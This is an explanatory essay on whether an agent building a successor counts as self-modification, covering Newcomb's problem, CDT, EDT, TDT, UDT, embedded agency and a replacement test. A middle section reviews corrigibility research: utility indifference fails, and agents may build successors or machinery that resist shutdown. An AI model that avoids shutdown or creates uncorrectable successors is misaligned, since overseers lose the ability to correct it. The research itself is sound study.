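# When building a successor agent counts as self-modification: identical copies, cruder versions, and agents with a different decision theory or utility function

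## The question, and the decision theory it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, where an agent is anything that picks among options based on what it believes and wants. People are agents, and so are chess programs in a limited sense, though most of the theory concerns idealised agents that calculate better than either. Some agents can build other agents, which gives them an indirect way to change. Instead of editing its own code, such an agent can write a second program, switch it on, and then switch itself off. A successor is any agent that another agent builds or switches on, whether or not the builder keeps running. The question is how to classify building one. It could be a way of changing oneself, or it could be an ordinary choice, like building a bridge, whose consequences happen to include another agent. This question belongs to decision theory and to agent foundations,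 the study of agents that reason about themselves and are part of the world they act on.

The question matters partly because of a claim that seems obvious. Some problems reward an agent only for what it does, not for how it thinks. An ideal decision-maker that expects to face only such problems seems to have no reason to become a different decision-maker, so it would never choose to modify itself.

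Suppose that agent is in America and has work to do in China. Events there need a response, and by the time the news has crossed the Pacific and an instruction has gone back, the best moment to act has passed. The agent has the materials to build another agent and could place it in China, where it would respond at once. Very likely it should. But then an ideal decision-maker has chosen to make a new decision-maker, on a problem that doesn't depend on how anyone thinks. If that counts as self-modification, the case seems to be a counterexample to the obvious claim.

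According to one reply, whether building a successor is self-modification depends on how the successor compares with its builder. Suppose an agent in America follows causal decision theory (CDT), which judges acts by what they cause, and builds an agent in China. If the two agents are identical, building the second is not self-modification, or only vacuously so, in the way that "do nothing" is technically a procedure. If the agent in China is a more primitive approximation to its builder, building it is a choice like any other the builder makes. If it runs a different theory, such as timeless decision theory (TDT) or updateless decision theory (UDT), both of which take account of more than causes, building it may be self-modification, but the job in China did not require a different theory.

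This sorting is a sensible start, but it has gaps. A successor could share its builder's decision theory but want different things, and it would fit none of the three kinds. The reasons for the verdicts are also inconsistent. The successor that runs TDT may count as a self-modification because its design differs from the builder's, but a crude approximation's design differs too. The sorting also leaves out what happens to the builder, which might go on working in America or might have to destroy itself to start the new agent. To judge whether these are real faults, we need to know what the theories are and what sort of problem each one suits.

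### Utilities and policies

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Because the agent is seldom sure which outcome an act will bring, it evaluates the act by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

The agent in America can use this directly. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that something in China will need a response tomorrow. A prompt response is worth 10, a late one is worth 2, and a day on which nothing happens is worth 10. If the agent builds nothing, any response will be late, so its expected utility is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6. Putting a fully competent successor in China reduces utility by 1, which leaves 9 whatever happens, so the agent should build it. Even a cruder successor, whose prompt responses were worth only 6,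 would bring 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 7.8, still slightly better than building nothing. The figures are invented, but the calculation is standard, and the agent never has to ask whether it is modifying itself.

A policy is a complete rule that fixes an action for every history of observations the agent might have. "Open the sluice if the river rises above four metres, otherwise wait" could be part of a policy. A decision theory is the rule that takes an agent from its beliefs and utility function to a choice. Two agents can run different decision theories and still follow the same policy in a wide range of circumstances, and someone who only watched them act in those circumstances could not tell them apart. A successor might therefore differ internally from its builder and still do what the builder would have done in every situation it actually meets.

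### Newcomb's problem and four theories

The usual way to tell decision theories apart is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to his colleagues in 1969. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) builds his case around it in *Timeless Decision Theory*. A being called the Predictor offers an agent two boxes, a clear one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, the Predictor has already forecast the choice, put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or nothing if it forecast two-boxing, and left. The agent has watched the Predictor play a thousand of these games and get every one right.

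| | One-boxing forecast | Two-boxing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, so it takes both boxes. The Predictor has already left, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. In either column of the table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The obvious objection is that agents who reason this way get $1,000 while the others get $1 million. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich, but this is no argument for being irrational.

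Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, treating the act itself as evidence about the world. Roughly, it picks the act it would be most glad to learn it had performed. In Newcomb's problem, even if the Predictor is right only 90 per cent of the time, an agent that one-boxes can expect $900,000 and one that two-boxes can expect $101,000, so an EDT agent takes only the opaque box.

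EDT has trouble with other problems. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which itself slightly protects against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of abstainers die; among everyone else, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing is the better choice with or without the gene. But chewing is also a sign that one has the gene, so on the usual analysis an EDT agent abstains. Some of EDT's defenders argue (the "tickle defence") that the agent would chew after all, but by their own account the same argument leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

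Yudkowsky intended TDT to both one-box and chew the gum. A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation it is running, wherever anyone runs or predicts that computation. Two working calculators that compute 7 × 8 must show the same number, even if they have no causal contact. An accurate Predictor is related to the agent in a similar way, because it has to work out what the agent's deliberation will conclude. So when the TDT agent considers one-boxing, it considers a world in which the Predictor also forecast one-boxing. It compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,000 for two-boxing, and leaves the clear box. The gene for abscesses, however, does not compute the agent's decision, so the agent treats the gene as fixed and chews the gum.

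UDT began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai models the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that calls the agent's program at various points. For each possible output, the agent works out how the larger program would run if its own program returned that output on that input, and it returns the one with the best result. In Newcomb's problem, the world calls the agent's program, or something logically equivalent to it, once when the Predictor fills the box and again when the agent chooses. Both calls must return the same output, so the run ends with $1,000,000 if that output is "one box" and $1,000 if it is "both boxes". A UDT agent therefore also takes one box.

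UDT is unusual because the agent keeps weighing possibilities by their original probabilities, even after it has ruled some of them out. Dai illustrates this with a case called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that now considers only worlds where the coin landed heads sees only a $100 loss from paying. A UDT agent still gives heads and tails equal weight. An agent that pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses ends with $100 either way. The UDT agent therefore pays, even though the coin has landed heads and paying can no longer benefit it.

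In Dai's first version of UDT, the agent chooses the output for each input separately. In later versions, it chooses a policy covering all inputs at once. UDT is simplest to define this way, as following the policy that looks best from one's prior beliefs, before any observation. TDT, UDT and their close relatives are called logical decision theories because they all treat a choice as the output of an algorithm.

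### What the payoff depends on

These puzzles differ in how much information about the agent can affect the outcome. Yudkowsky makes this precise by examining a problem's mechanism, the procedure that determines what each agent ends up with.

A problem is action-determined if its mechanism depends on no property of the agent except actions the agent has already taken. In his example, an agent chooses between two buttons. The brown one trips a lever that delivers $1,000, and the orange one pops a balloon that releases $10,000. The orange button has the same effect no matter who presses it, why they press it, or whether anyone expected it.

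In a decision-determined problem, the mechanism may also refer to what the agent would decide, as long as the agent actually faces that decision at some point in the problem. It may not refer to anything else about the agent. Newcomb's problem qualifies because its mechanism uses only the agent's disposition to choose one box or two, first when the Predictor fills the opaque box and again when the agent chooses. An agent that one-boxes after long thought gets the same million as an agent that one-boxes because it always takes whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Nozick's original version does not qualify because its Predictor also responds to how the agent decides. In a footnote, he had the Predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone it expected to decide by tossing a coin.

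Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since a mechanism that refers only to actual actions also meets the looser condition, but the reverse does not hold. Some problems belong to neither class. Yudkowsky describes a superintelligence that will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent picks a box by alphabetical order, and by no other method. An agent that picks the right box by a different method still does badly.

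Yudkowsky argues that no agent of any design can outdo a CDT agent on action-determined problems, which makes the claim about self-modification plausible. The work in China looks action-determined, because nobody in the story predicts the agent's choices and rewards it based on the prediction. A successor there may still achieve more than its builder could from America, but the advantage would come from being closer to events rather than from a better decision theory.

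CDT loses this guarantee on decision-determined problems. A defender of CDT can answer that such problems are unfair, or at least very unusual, since people rarely face a Predictor. Yudkowsky's best reply borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is stranded in the desert, and the only driver for miles is selfish and a good judge of character. The rescue would cost the driver $20 in food and petrol. The man promises to pay $100 when he gets home, but by then he will have nothing to gain by paying. If he is the sort of person who would not pay, the driver can tell, and leaves him there. The driver has to guess what others will do because he wants to make a profit, not because he has a grudge against rational people or a theory of rationality. Agents who live among other agents will face problems like this even if there are no superintelligences. Yudkowsky adds that the guess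 need not be a good one. If others' treatment of an agent depends even very slightly on what they foresee it doing, CDT's calculation of expected utility is slightly wrong. His argument does not settle how often the error is large enough to change what an agent does.

### A dispute about a word and a dispute about reasons

Arguments about successors often conflate two questions: what the word "self-modification" refers to, and which successors an agent has reason to build. The agent in America started building after comparing 9 with 7.6, so it could answer the second question without raising the first.

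Both questions bear on the claim that an ideal CDT agent, if it expects only action-determined problems, will never modify itself. On the figures above, the agent has reason to build the crude successor, whose prompt responses are worth only 6. If building it is self-modification, the claim is false. If the term excludes crude successors, the claim may well be true, but anyone who defines it that way needs a reason other than wanting to keep the claim. A test of whether the agent would let another agent face the problem in its place might provide one.

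The term "self-modification" fits well enough when the successor runs a different decision theory. The harder question is when a CDT agent would want to build such a successor. It doesn't need one for the job in China. But if it expects to meet the Predictor, it has reason to build an agent that takes one box, because doing so would gain it about a million dollars.

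## Is changing oneself a different kind of act from building something?

An agent that expects to meet Newcomb's Predictor can prepare in two ways. It can rewrite its own decision procedure so that it will take one box, or it can write a second program that takes one box and send that to play instead. If it acts before the Predictor makes its forecast, the two methods work equally well, and the agent can justify both by the same calculation. So if self-modification is a distinct kind of act, the difference must lie in something other than the payoff.

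### The machine that changes

The simplest answer follows ordinary usage, in which an agent modifies itself only when it changes the physical thing that does the acting. Otherwise it is just making something. A surgeon who operates on a patient hasn't operated on herself. This is easy to test by checking whether the program has changed on the computer the agent was running on. On this view, it is a misuse of the word to call it "self-modification" when a machine builds another machine and leaves itself unchanged.

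Copies are a problem for this physical view. Suppose an agent runs on computer A and can also use computer B. It could copy itself to B and edit the copy, or back up its code to B and then edit itself.

| | Computer A | Computer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alters a copy | old code | new code |
| Agent edits itself and keeps a backup | new code | old code |

On the physical view, only the agent that keeps a backup has modified itself. But if the two computers are identical and only the new code keeps running, both cases end with one computer running the new code and the other storing the old code. They differ only in which computer does which, and an agent that wants the new code to run has no reason to care about that.

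A defender of the physical view can answer that computers are seldom identical. Computer A may control the sluice gates on a river while B controls nothing. It then matters a great deal which one gets the new code, but only because A controls the gates. If the agent connected the gates to B instead, people downstream should worry about the program on B, even though the agent never ran there. The physical view classifies all these cases clearly, but it uses a distinction that neither the agent nor anyone affected by it has reason to care about.

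### Agents, but not toasters

A broader definition avoids the trouble with copies. An agent modifies itself whenever it builds an agent of roughly its own power or greater, wherever the new agent runs. Building a toaster doesn't count. The case for this definition rests on the concept's purpose. Someone who tries to prove that an agent will keep its goals through a million rounds of self-modification wants to know what will happen in the world. The proof would be of little use if it stopped applying as soon as the agent used a new computer. It should therefore cover every method of self-modification, and building another agent seems to be one.

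The difficulty is how to measure "power". In this context the word usually means optimisation power, roughly how well an agent can steer events towards the outcomes it prefers. The crude successor in China is weaker than its builder on equal terms, but the builder is in America and always responds late, so the successor is more powerful for the job that needs doing. Building it is therefore an ordinary choice if we measure skill on equal terms, but self-modification if we measure what each agent can achieve from where it is. Neither measure is obviously wrong, and there are others, such as speed of calculation or the range of tasks an agent can handle. It also matters when we measure power, since a successor that learns may start out weaker than its builder and end up stronger.

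Even with an agreed measure of power, power seems to be the wrong criterion. Suppose the builder hands everything it controls to a weaker successor and then switches itself off, so that the successor makes all later decisions in its place. If the builder had instead deleted half its own code and become that same weaker agent, everyone would call that self-modification. The power-based definition excludes the handover, although both acts leave the same agent in control of the same things.

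One repair is to replace power with control. An agent would then modify itself when something it builds takes over decisions it would otherwise have made. This deals with the handover, but it would also count building the toaster as self-modification. Someone who browns bread over a fire has to keep judging whether it is done, and a toaster's timer takes over that judgement. A definition could set a threshold high enough to ignore such a tiny transfer of control. But the threshold would depend on how much the decisions matter, and it would no longer mark a difference in kind between agents and toasters.

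### Only engineering

If changing oneself differs from building something only in degree, perhaps nobody needs the distinction. Self-modification would then be a branch of engineering, and an agent that got engineering right would get self-modification right too. The agent would ask whether changing a line of code will make things better, whether that code is part of its own program or the program that runs a lift. An agent with special rules for changing itself would still use its ordinary rules for building things, and some of those things might be agents. On this view, any theorem worth having about self-modification should hold for all actions, and its statement need not mention self-modification.

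People who think self-modification is especially dangerous sometimes argue that an agent can recover from almost any mistake, except one that destroys everything at once or one that corrupts its own code. Supporters of the engineering view have a good reply, which is that these exceptions aren't two separate kinds of danger. If an agent leaves its own code alone but builds a new agent with disastrous goals, its mistake could count as either one.

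The main objection rests on the claim that an ideal CDT agent that expects only action-determined problems will never modify itself. That seems true, although such an agent will plainly choose to do some things. So at least one claim appears to hold for self-modification but not for actions in general, which would mean that the concept picks out a real distinction. But the argument still needs an independent definition of self-modification. Formal models can supply one by giving the agent a separate move for changing itself, though it is hard to say what that move corresponds to when the agent is assembling parts in a workshop.

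The concept of self-modification could still be useful without a sharp definition, as the concept "human" is. Suppose someone wants a machine to make paperclips and worries that it will turn itself into a machine that makes staples. That worry makes sense even if nobody can say exactly what counts as self-modification, but it also makes sense without the concept. The owner doesn't want a future full of staples, and would object to one even if the original machine kept its goal of making paperclips and its successor made the staples.

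The engineering view goes too far in treating all construction alike. An engineer can check a bridge by calculating the loads it will bear, but an agent can't calculate all of a cleverer successor's choices in advance, because if it could, it wouldn't need the successor's cleverness. It needs some reason to trust decisions it can't predict. Mistakes are also harder to correct, since the faulty decision-maker may be in charge of the repairs. But an agent that makes itself cleverer faces the same two difficulties, so they give no reason to put self-modification and building a successor in separate categories.

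### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that the separation between changing oneself and building something comes from a mistaken picture of what an agent is. They compare Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to improve. Alexei sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Emmy is smaller than her world, is made of the same sort of material, and can reason about and change herself. They call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

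Much of the theory of rational choice is about agents like Alexei, who are separate from their environment. Demski and Garrabrant's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI takes actions, receives observations and rewards, and considers every environment that a computer could simulate. But no computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

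Alexei doesn't need to distinguish between changing himself and building something, because nothing he does in the game can alter him. Emmy can alter herself, but she doesn't need the distinction either, because her choices affect the world and tomorrow's Emmy is part of it. Demski and Garrabrant write that to an embedded agent, "the future self is not privileged". Emmy can affect who pursues her goals tomorrow by learning, by rewriting herself or by building someone else. In each case, an agent determines what a more capable agent will be like and wants it to serve the first agent's current goals. Demski and Garrabrant call this robust delegation. Their examples include a person who builds an AI system, an agent that needs to trust its later selves, and an AI system that builds a successor more intelligent than itself.

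Garrabrant put the point more bluntly in a comment under *Robust Delegation* (2018), a LessWrong post by Demski (as abramdemski) and Garrabrant. He thinks the two acts feel different to people because they change themselves all the time but can't easily make and change a clone of themselves. He says this difference is not fundamental. It may hardly exist for a program, which can often copy itself as easily as it can edit itself.

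The best support for their view is that changing oneself and building another agent raise the same problems of trust. Someone planning a visit to a new city chooses a route but not each footstep, and trusts their later self with the rest. This trust is surprisingly hard to justify. An agent might trust its later self because it trusts whatever its own reasoning proves. But by Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A system that trusted its own proofs in general could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. An agent that trusts its later self for no reason can avoid this inconsistency, but it may put off a task forever, confident each day that tomorrow's self will do it. Both problems arise whether or not the trusted agent runs on the same computer.

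A straightforward objection is that an agent is an algorithm, and writing a separate algorithm elsewhere in the environment leaves the first one unchanged, so building a successor is not meaningfully self-modification. This improves on the physical view by identifying the agent with its program instead of the hardware that runs it.

But it is not clear where the agent's algorithm ends. Imagine an agent with three parts: a main program that chooses actions, an analyser that scores how well the main program is doing, and a writer that produces replacements for it. If the agent is just the main program, then the writer is part of its environment, and when the writer overwrites the main program, this looks more like one agent replacing another than like an agent changing itself. If the agent is all three parts, then its algorithm already includes the procedure for replacing the main program.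 The agent is following its algorithm when that procedure runs, so it is no longer obvious that even editing its own code changes it. If the algorithm includes the whole environment, then everything that happens is part of running it.

The objection therefore depends on a boundary around the agent, and an embedded agent has no built-in boundary. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about two robots with the same code and experiences. One of the robots might think it controls both robots' actions or only its own, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself. An agent also need not identify itself with the algorithm it started with, though that raises the question of what makes a later agent the same agent.

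Demski and Garrabrant accept one difference. An agent that builds another agent faces the problem of value loading, or getting the right goals into an agent, "more directly" than one that relies on its future self. An agent that improves its own memory can leave its goals unchanged without knowing how to write them down, but one that builds a successor from scratch has to specify goals it may not fully understand. A powerful successor can then magnify a slight difference between what its builder asked for and what its builder wanted.

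This is a real difficulty, but self-modification can raise it too. An agent that copies itself exactly passes on its goals without having to state them, while one that rewrites itself completely may have to state them all. The risk depends on whether the goals carry over intact. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between keeping one's goals and building a successor that shares them, but their claim doesn't cover successors with different goals.

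A separate successor can also leave its builder running. The two may then help or obstruct each other, and the builder may be able to correct a mistake. This could easily decide whether a successor is worth building, but the agent can weigh it like any other consequence, without needing a special category of act. The embedded view seems right about which successors an agent has reason to build. It doesn't settle how to use the word "self-modification", which can matter when the word appears in a rule.

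### What a rule about self-modification covers

A rule that governs only the edits an agent makes to its own code presupposes the physical view and doesn't apply to successors. If the rule is meant to preserve some property of the agent, such as its willingness to shut down, it is incomplete, because the agent could still build a successor without that property.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though agents usually have reasons to resist one. One of their requirements is that the system preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, both when it modifies itself and when it creates new subsystems. It may create new agents only if those agents are corrigible too.

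"Corrigibility" describes a simple case with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, represents what the programmers want in normal operation, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. U_S has to depend on both of the agent's actions, because the first might have been to build a successor that can't be shut down. If U_S depended only on whether the last action shut down the original hardware, it would reward the agent even if that successor were still running.

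Even this is not enough. Soares and colleagues examine a method called utility indifference, a variation on a technique by Stuart Armstrong, which aims to stop the agent from caring whether anyone presses the button. If nobody presses it, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

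Here E is the expected value, given the first action and whether anyone pressed the button. The correction replaces what the agent expects from U_S with what it would have expected from U_N, so the agent expects the same utility with or without a press, whatever it does first.

Unfortunately, this also removes the agent's reason to care whether the things it builds will shut down. In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose that making the machinery stop on command is slightly inconvenient, but that its failure to stop during a shutdown would be disastrous. The following calculation uses invented figures.

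| Machinery | Expected U_N, not pressed | Expected U_S, pressed | Correction | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on command | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Does not stop | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent prefers the machinery that doesn't stop, by one unit, whether or not anyone presses the button. The disaster doesn't change this preference, because the correction fully compensates the agent for it. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will accept any loss in U_S, however large, for any gain in U_N, however small. They draw the same conclusion for an agent that acquires hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own source code. The method fails whether or not the machinery counts as part of the agent.

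They also ask how many resources an agent should devote to preserving its shutdown behaviour. The answer can't be "whatever it takes", because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. A requirement that covers everything an agent builds therefore needs some limit, which brings back the toaster problem.

Later papers differ in how much of this they cover. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) focuses on whether, in specified circumstances, an agent shuts down on request and refrains from preventing requests. It leaves out the preservation of safety measures. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) includes successors but divides them into sub-agents, which work for the builder, and replacements. For replacements, it argues that the agent has an incentive to protect its reward function, which encodes the shutdown behaviour.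 This treats handing over to a replacement much like staying the same. The paper argues separately that the agent will avoid building sub-agents that can't be shut down.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also needs two arguments, despite observing that changing an agent's goal can be thought of as shutting it down and replacing it with a different agent. Hudson's method lets an agent refuse changes to its goal without penalty, then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. To remove any incentive for the agent to change its own goal deliberately, Hudson gives the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before it carries the action out, so any change it makes to itself comes too late to affect the reward.

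That argument about timing doesn't ensure that new agents will be corrigible. Hudson adds a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible or that would create others that aren't. The penalty is large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain under its original goal. The proof assumes we already know which actions incur the penalty, and Hudson leaves it to other work to fully define the actions that create new agents. For the near term, Hudson suggests applying the penalty to actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This is a reasonable stopgap while people build agents by training neural networks, but it isn't a general test for when building something amounts to building an agent.

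## Would the agent let another agent face the problem?

A commenter in *death note anonymity and information theory*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests defining self-modification by the agent's preferences. Most other definitions depend on what the agent builds, such as which machine it runs on, how powerful it is, or what it takes control of. Suppose that just before the agent faces a problem, someone offers to let a different agent face it instead. If there is any agent it would accept as a replacement, it counts as self-modifying on that problem. The offer can be hypothetical, since its purpose is to identify what the agent prefers.

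### The replacement test

Call the agent A and a possible replacement B. Let V_A(X) be the expected utility of having X face the problem, as A calculates it from its own beliefs and its own utility function. Then A self-modifies on the problem if there is some B for which

V_A(B) > V_A(A)

Both sides of the comparison use A's utility function, so B's goals matter only because they affect what B does. Suppose A wants paperclips and expects to make 40 if it faces the problem itself. B wants staples, but A expects B's methods to leave 50 paperclips as scrap. A should let B face the problem, even though B has a different goal.

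The inequality has to be strict. An exact copy of A would do just as well as A, so if a tie were enough, every agent would self-modify on every problem.

The test makes self-modification relative to a problem, since the same agent may prefer to face one problem itself and leave another to a replacement. Yudkowsky writes that he has never seen a formal framework for comparing the expected utilities of decision algorithms in the abstract. He thinks we need a specific problem, where we can work out what each algorithm would do, to show formally that an agent would prefer a different one. The replacement test doesn't need an abstract framework because it compares agents on a specific problem.

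### What an action-determined problem leaves out

The commenter wanted to defend the claim that an ideal CDT agent that expects only action-determined problems never self-modifies. The commenter's strict definition of such a problem has four parts:

1. The agent comes into existence out of nowhere. Nothing in the universe caused it, and nothing in the universe could have predicted it.
2. It receives a list of options.
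3. It chooses one.
4. It disappears.

The first part matters most, because a Predictor can't fill a box in response to an agent it had no way of foreseeing. The commenter was unsure whether the last part was necessary, but something like it seems to be. An agent that survived its choice could meet an inspector who fined it for having calculated expected utilities, and its payoff would then depend on how it thought. The commenter accepted that no real problem fits the definition, and compared the definition to an ideal straight line, which is a useful approximation.

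Taken literally, this definition doesn't fit the replacement test. In the test, A must be able to accept or decline replacement before the problem, but an agent that has just come from nowhere has had no chance to do so. And if A chooses B, B hasn't come from nowhere, because A caused it to be there.

A similar difficulty led the commenter to describe two ways of looking at the agent in China. If everything the agent does is a consequence its builder predicted, the builder's problem is action-determined, but building the agent isn't self-modification. If it is an independent agent, building it is self-modification, but the problem isn't action-determined. The claim holds either way, but only because no successor could be a counterexample to it.

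A looser definition from the same discussion is more useful. It defines an action-determined problem as a list of options, each leading to a probability distribution over outcomes, where each outcome has a utility. This definition doesn't specify where the agent came from, and it is precise enough to support a proof.

### Why no replacement does better

Call the options a_1, …, a_n. By A's beliefs, option a_i leads to outcome o with probability p_i(o), so its expected utility is

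EU(a_i) = Σ p_i(o) × U_A(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. A may not know which option B would choose, so let q_i be the probability A gives to B's choosing a_i. Because the outcome depends only on the chosen option,

V_A(B) = q_1 × EU(a_1) + … + q_n × EU(a_n)

The probabilities q_i add up to 1, so V_A(B) is a weighted average of the options' expected utilities and can't exceed the largest of them. An ideal CDT agent chooses an option with the largest expected utility, so V_A(A) equals that largest value. Therefore V_A(B) ≤ V_A(A) for every B, and no replacement brings a gain.

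In Yudkowsky's two-button problem, the orange button pays $10,000 and the other pays $1,000. If A thinks B is 90 per cent likely to press the orange button, then V_A(B) = 0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $9,100, while A would get $10,000 by facing the problem itself. However clever B is, it can't get more than $10,000, because neither button pays more.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definition of the problem. It doesn't depend on CDT, and any theory that picks the best option on the list would do equally well. The agent's decision theory matters more when the agent draws up the list, which has to include everything its act affects. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, pressing the orange button also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit on Wednesday, but the agent ignores the deposit when deciding. It presses the orange button and does worse than an agent that took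 the deposit into account. However, it wouldn't accept that agent as a replacement if it also ignored the deposit when judging replacements, so the test can detect only faults that A is able to see.

The result is also slightly weaker than the original claim that the agent will always choose not to self-modify, because the proof shows only that the agent never gains by self-modifying. A machine that can only press orange buttons would do as well as A on this problem, so A would be indifferent and might replace itself with that machine. To prove the original claim, we have to add either a small penalty for self-modifying or a rule that A stays as it is unless it would gain by changing.

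### Five assumptions

The proof assumes that A and B have the same options, which need not be true of a successor. In one version of the China story, A is in America and can only press a button that destroys it and switches on another agent in China. The other agent exists from the start, so we can suppose it is as poor as we like, provided it is better than nothing. If A expects a utility of 2 from leaving the button alone and 5 from what the other agent will do, it should press. But the two agents have different options, because only the other agent can respond in time.

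The formula for V_A(B) also assumes that A and B have the same information. Suppose A has to call a coin that someone has already tossed, and a correct call pays $10. A can only guess, so it expects $5. B saw how the coin landed, so A expects $10 from letting B call it. The formula fails here because B's choice depends on which outcome each option will bring.

Computation must also be free. Suppose a puzzle pays $20 and each minute of thought costs $1. If A needs six minutes and B needs one, A expects $14 from solving it and $19 from leaving it to B, even though both would give the same answer. This assumption is easy to miss when an agent is called "ideal", because an ideal agent's calculations cost nothing.

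A must not be rewarded for the replacement itself. If a bystander gives A $50 to step aside, A gains $50 even though B will press the orange button just as A would have. Being replaced could also raise A's utility directly, if A disliked being the kind of agent it is. Yudkowsky describes the opposite case, an agent so proud of its way of thinking that no sum of money would persuade it to change. It would refuse every replacement, but only because it puts an enormous value on staying the same.

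The final condition is that nobody can read the agent's code and treat the agent differently because of it. This condition fails in a gentler version of Yudkowsky's problem about choosing by alphabetical order, where box A holds $1,000,000 only if the Predictor believes the agent will choose alphabetically. An agent that foresees this problem has reason to start choosing alphabetically, or to send another agent that does. It would need only a small patch. It could still maximise expected utility except during a particular hour on a particular date, when it would take the alphabetically first of two labelled boxes.

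The forum post *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* describes a mother who offers to pay for her child's lunch if the child, a self-modifying agent, will make itself find eating animals repulsive. She can tell if it is lying. The agent declines because a free lunch isn't worth the change, though a large enough payment would presumably have persuaded it. This case breaks two assumptions, since the mother offers to pay for the change itself and can tell whether it has happened.

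Without three of these assumptions (equal options, equal information and free computation), the test wrongly counts ordinary delegation as self-modification. Someone who is locked out would rather a locksmith faced the problem, but she doesn't modify herself by calling one. The assumptions exclude such cases by giving A and B the same options, information and resources, so that they can differ only in how they decide. This restricted test doesn't apply to the job in China, where the successor is useful because of its location. The China case therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but the theorem doesn't settle how to classify the successor either. The restricted test shows only whether an agent with a given decision theory would rather have a different one.

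### Approving of one's own design

Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it would wish to have a different one. By his account, CDT is reflectively consistent on action-determined problems but not on Newcomb's problem. He counts inconsistency against an algorithm only on problems that treat agents fairly, because a superintelligence could threaten any agent into changing its algorithm.

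Researchers who study agents that build successors call a design reflectively consistent if an agent with that design approves of building a successor with the same design. *Reflective stability*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines a stronger condition. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it will build only successors that think similarly in that respect. A paperclip maximiser is ordinarily stable in wanting paperclips, because a successor that wanted something else would make fewer of them. The same agent could be unstable in how it makes decisions.

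A satisficer can be reflectively consistent without being stable. It accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, even if a better plan exists. It will approve of building another satisficer if it expects the result to reach the threshold. For the same reason, it may approve of building a maximiser, which always takes the option with the highest expected utility.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer has a positive reason to become a maximiser. A maximiser produces at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, because the satisficer sometimes settles for less. If the satisficer's plan is complicated and self-modification is simple, the easiest way to reach its target may be to become a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the plan.

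One reader described a game in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser, so it isn't even reflectively consistent. Sally is on a game show and wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. She knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would wait for the 10, so its expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets the target.

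The example depends heavily on how "satisficer" is defined. Once Sally has won the toss, waiting for 10 paperclips would also meet her target, and under the basic definition only a further rule, such as always taking the first acceptable offer, would stop her from waiting. If her utility function has a cap, so that a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to her, both strategies have an expected utility of 8.5 and she has no reason to rewrite herself. If she chose her whole strategy before the toss and then stuck to it, as a UDT agent would, she could plan to wait for the 10 without rewriting herself.

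Satisficers also show that an agent may accept a replacement without gaining from it. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 that expects 12 from facing a problem itself might still accept a replacement that would bring only 10, since 10 is enough. The inequality therefore matches the original test only for agents that maximise.

### A hundred small bets

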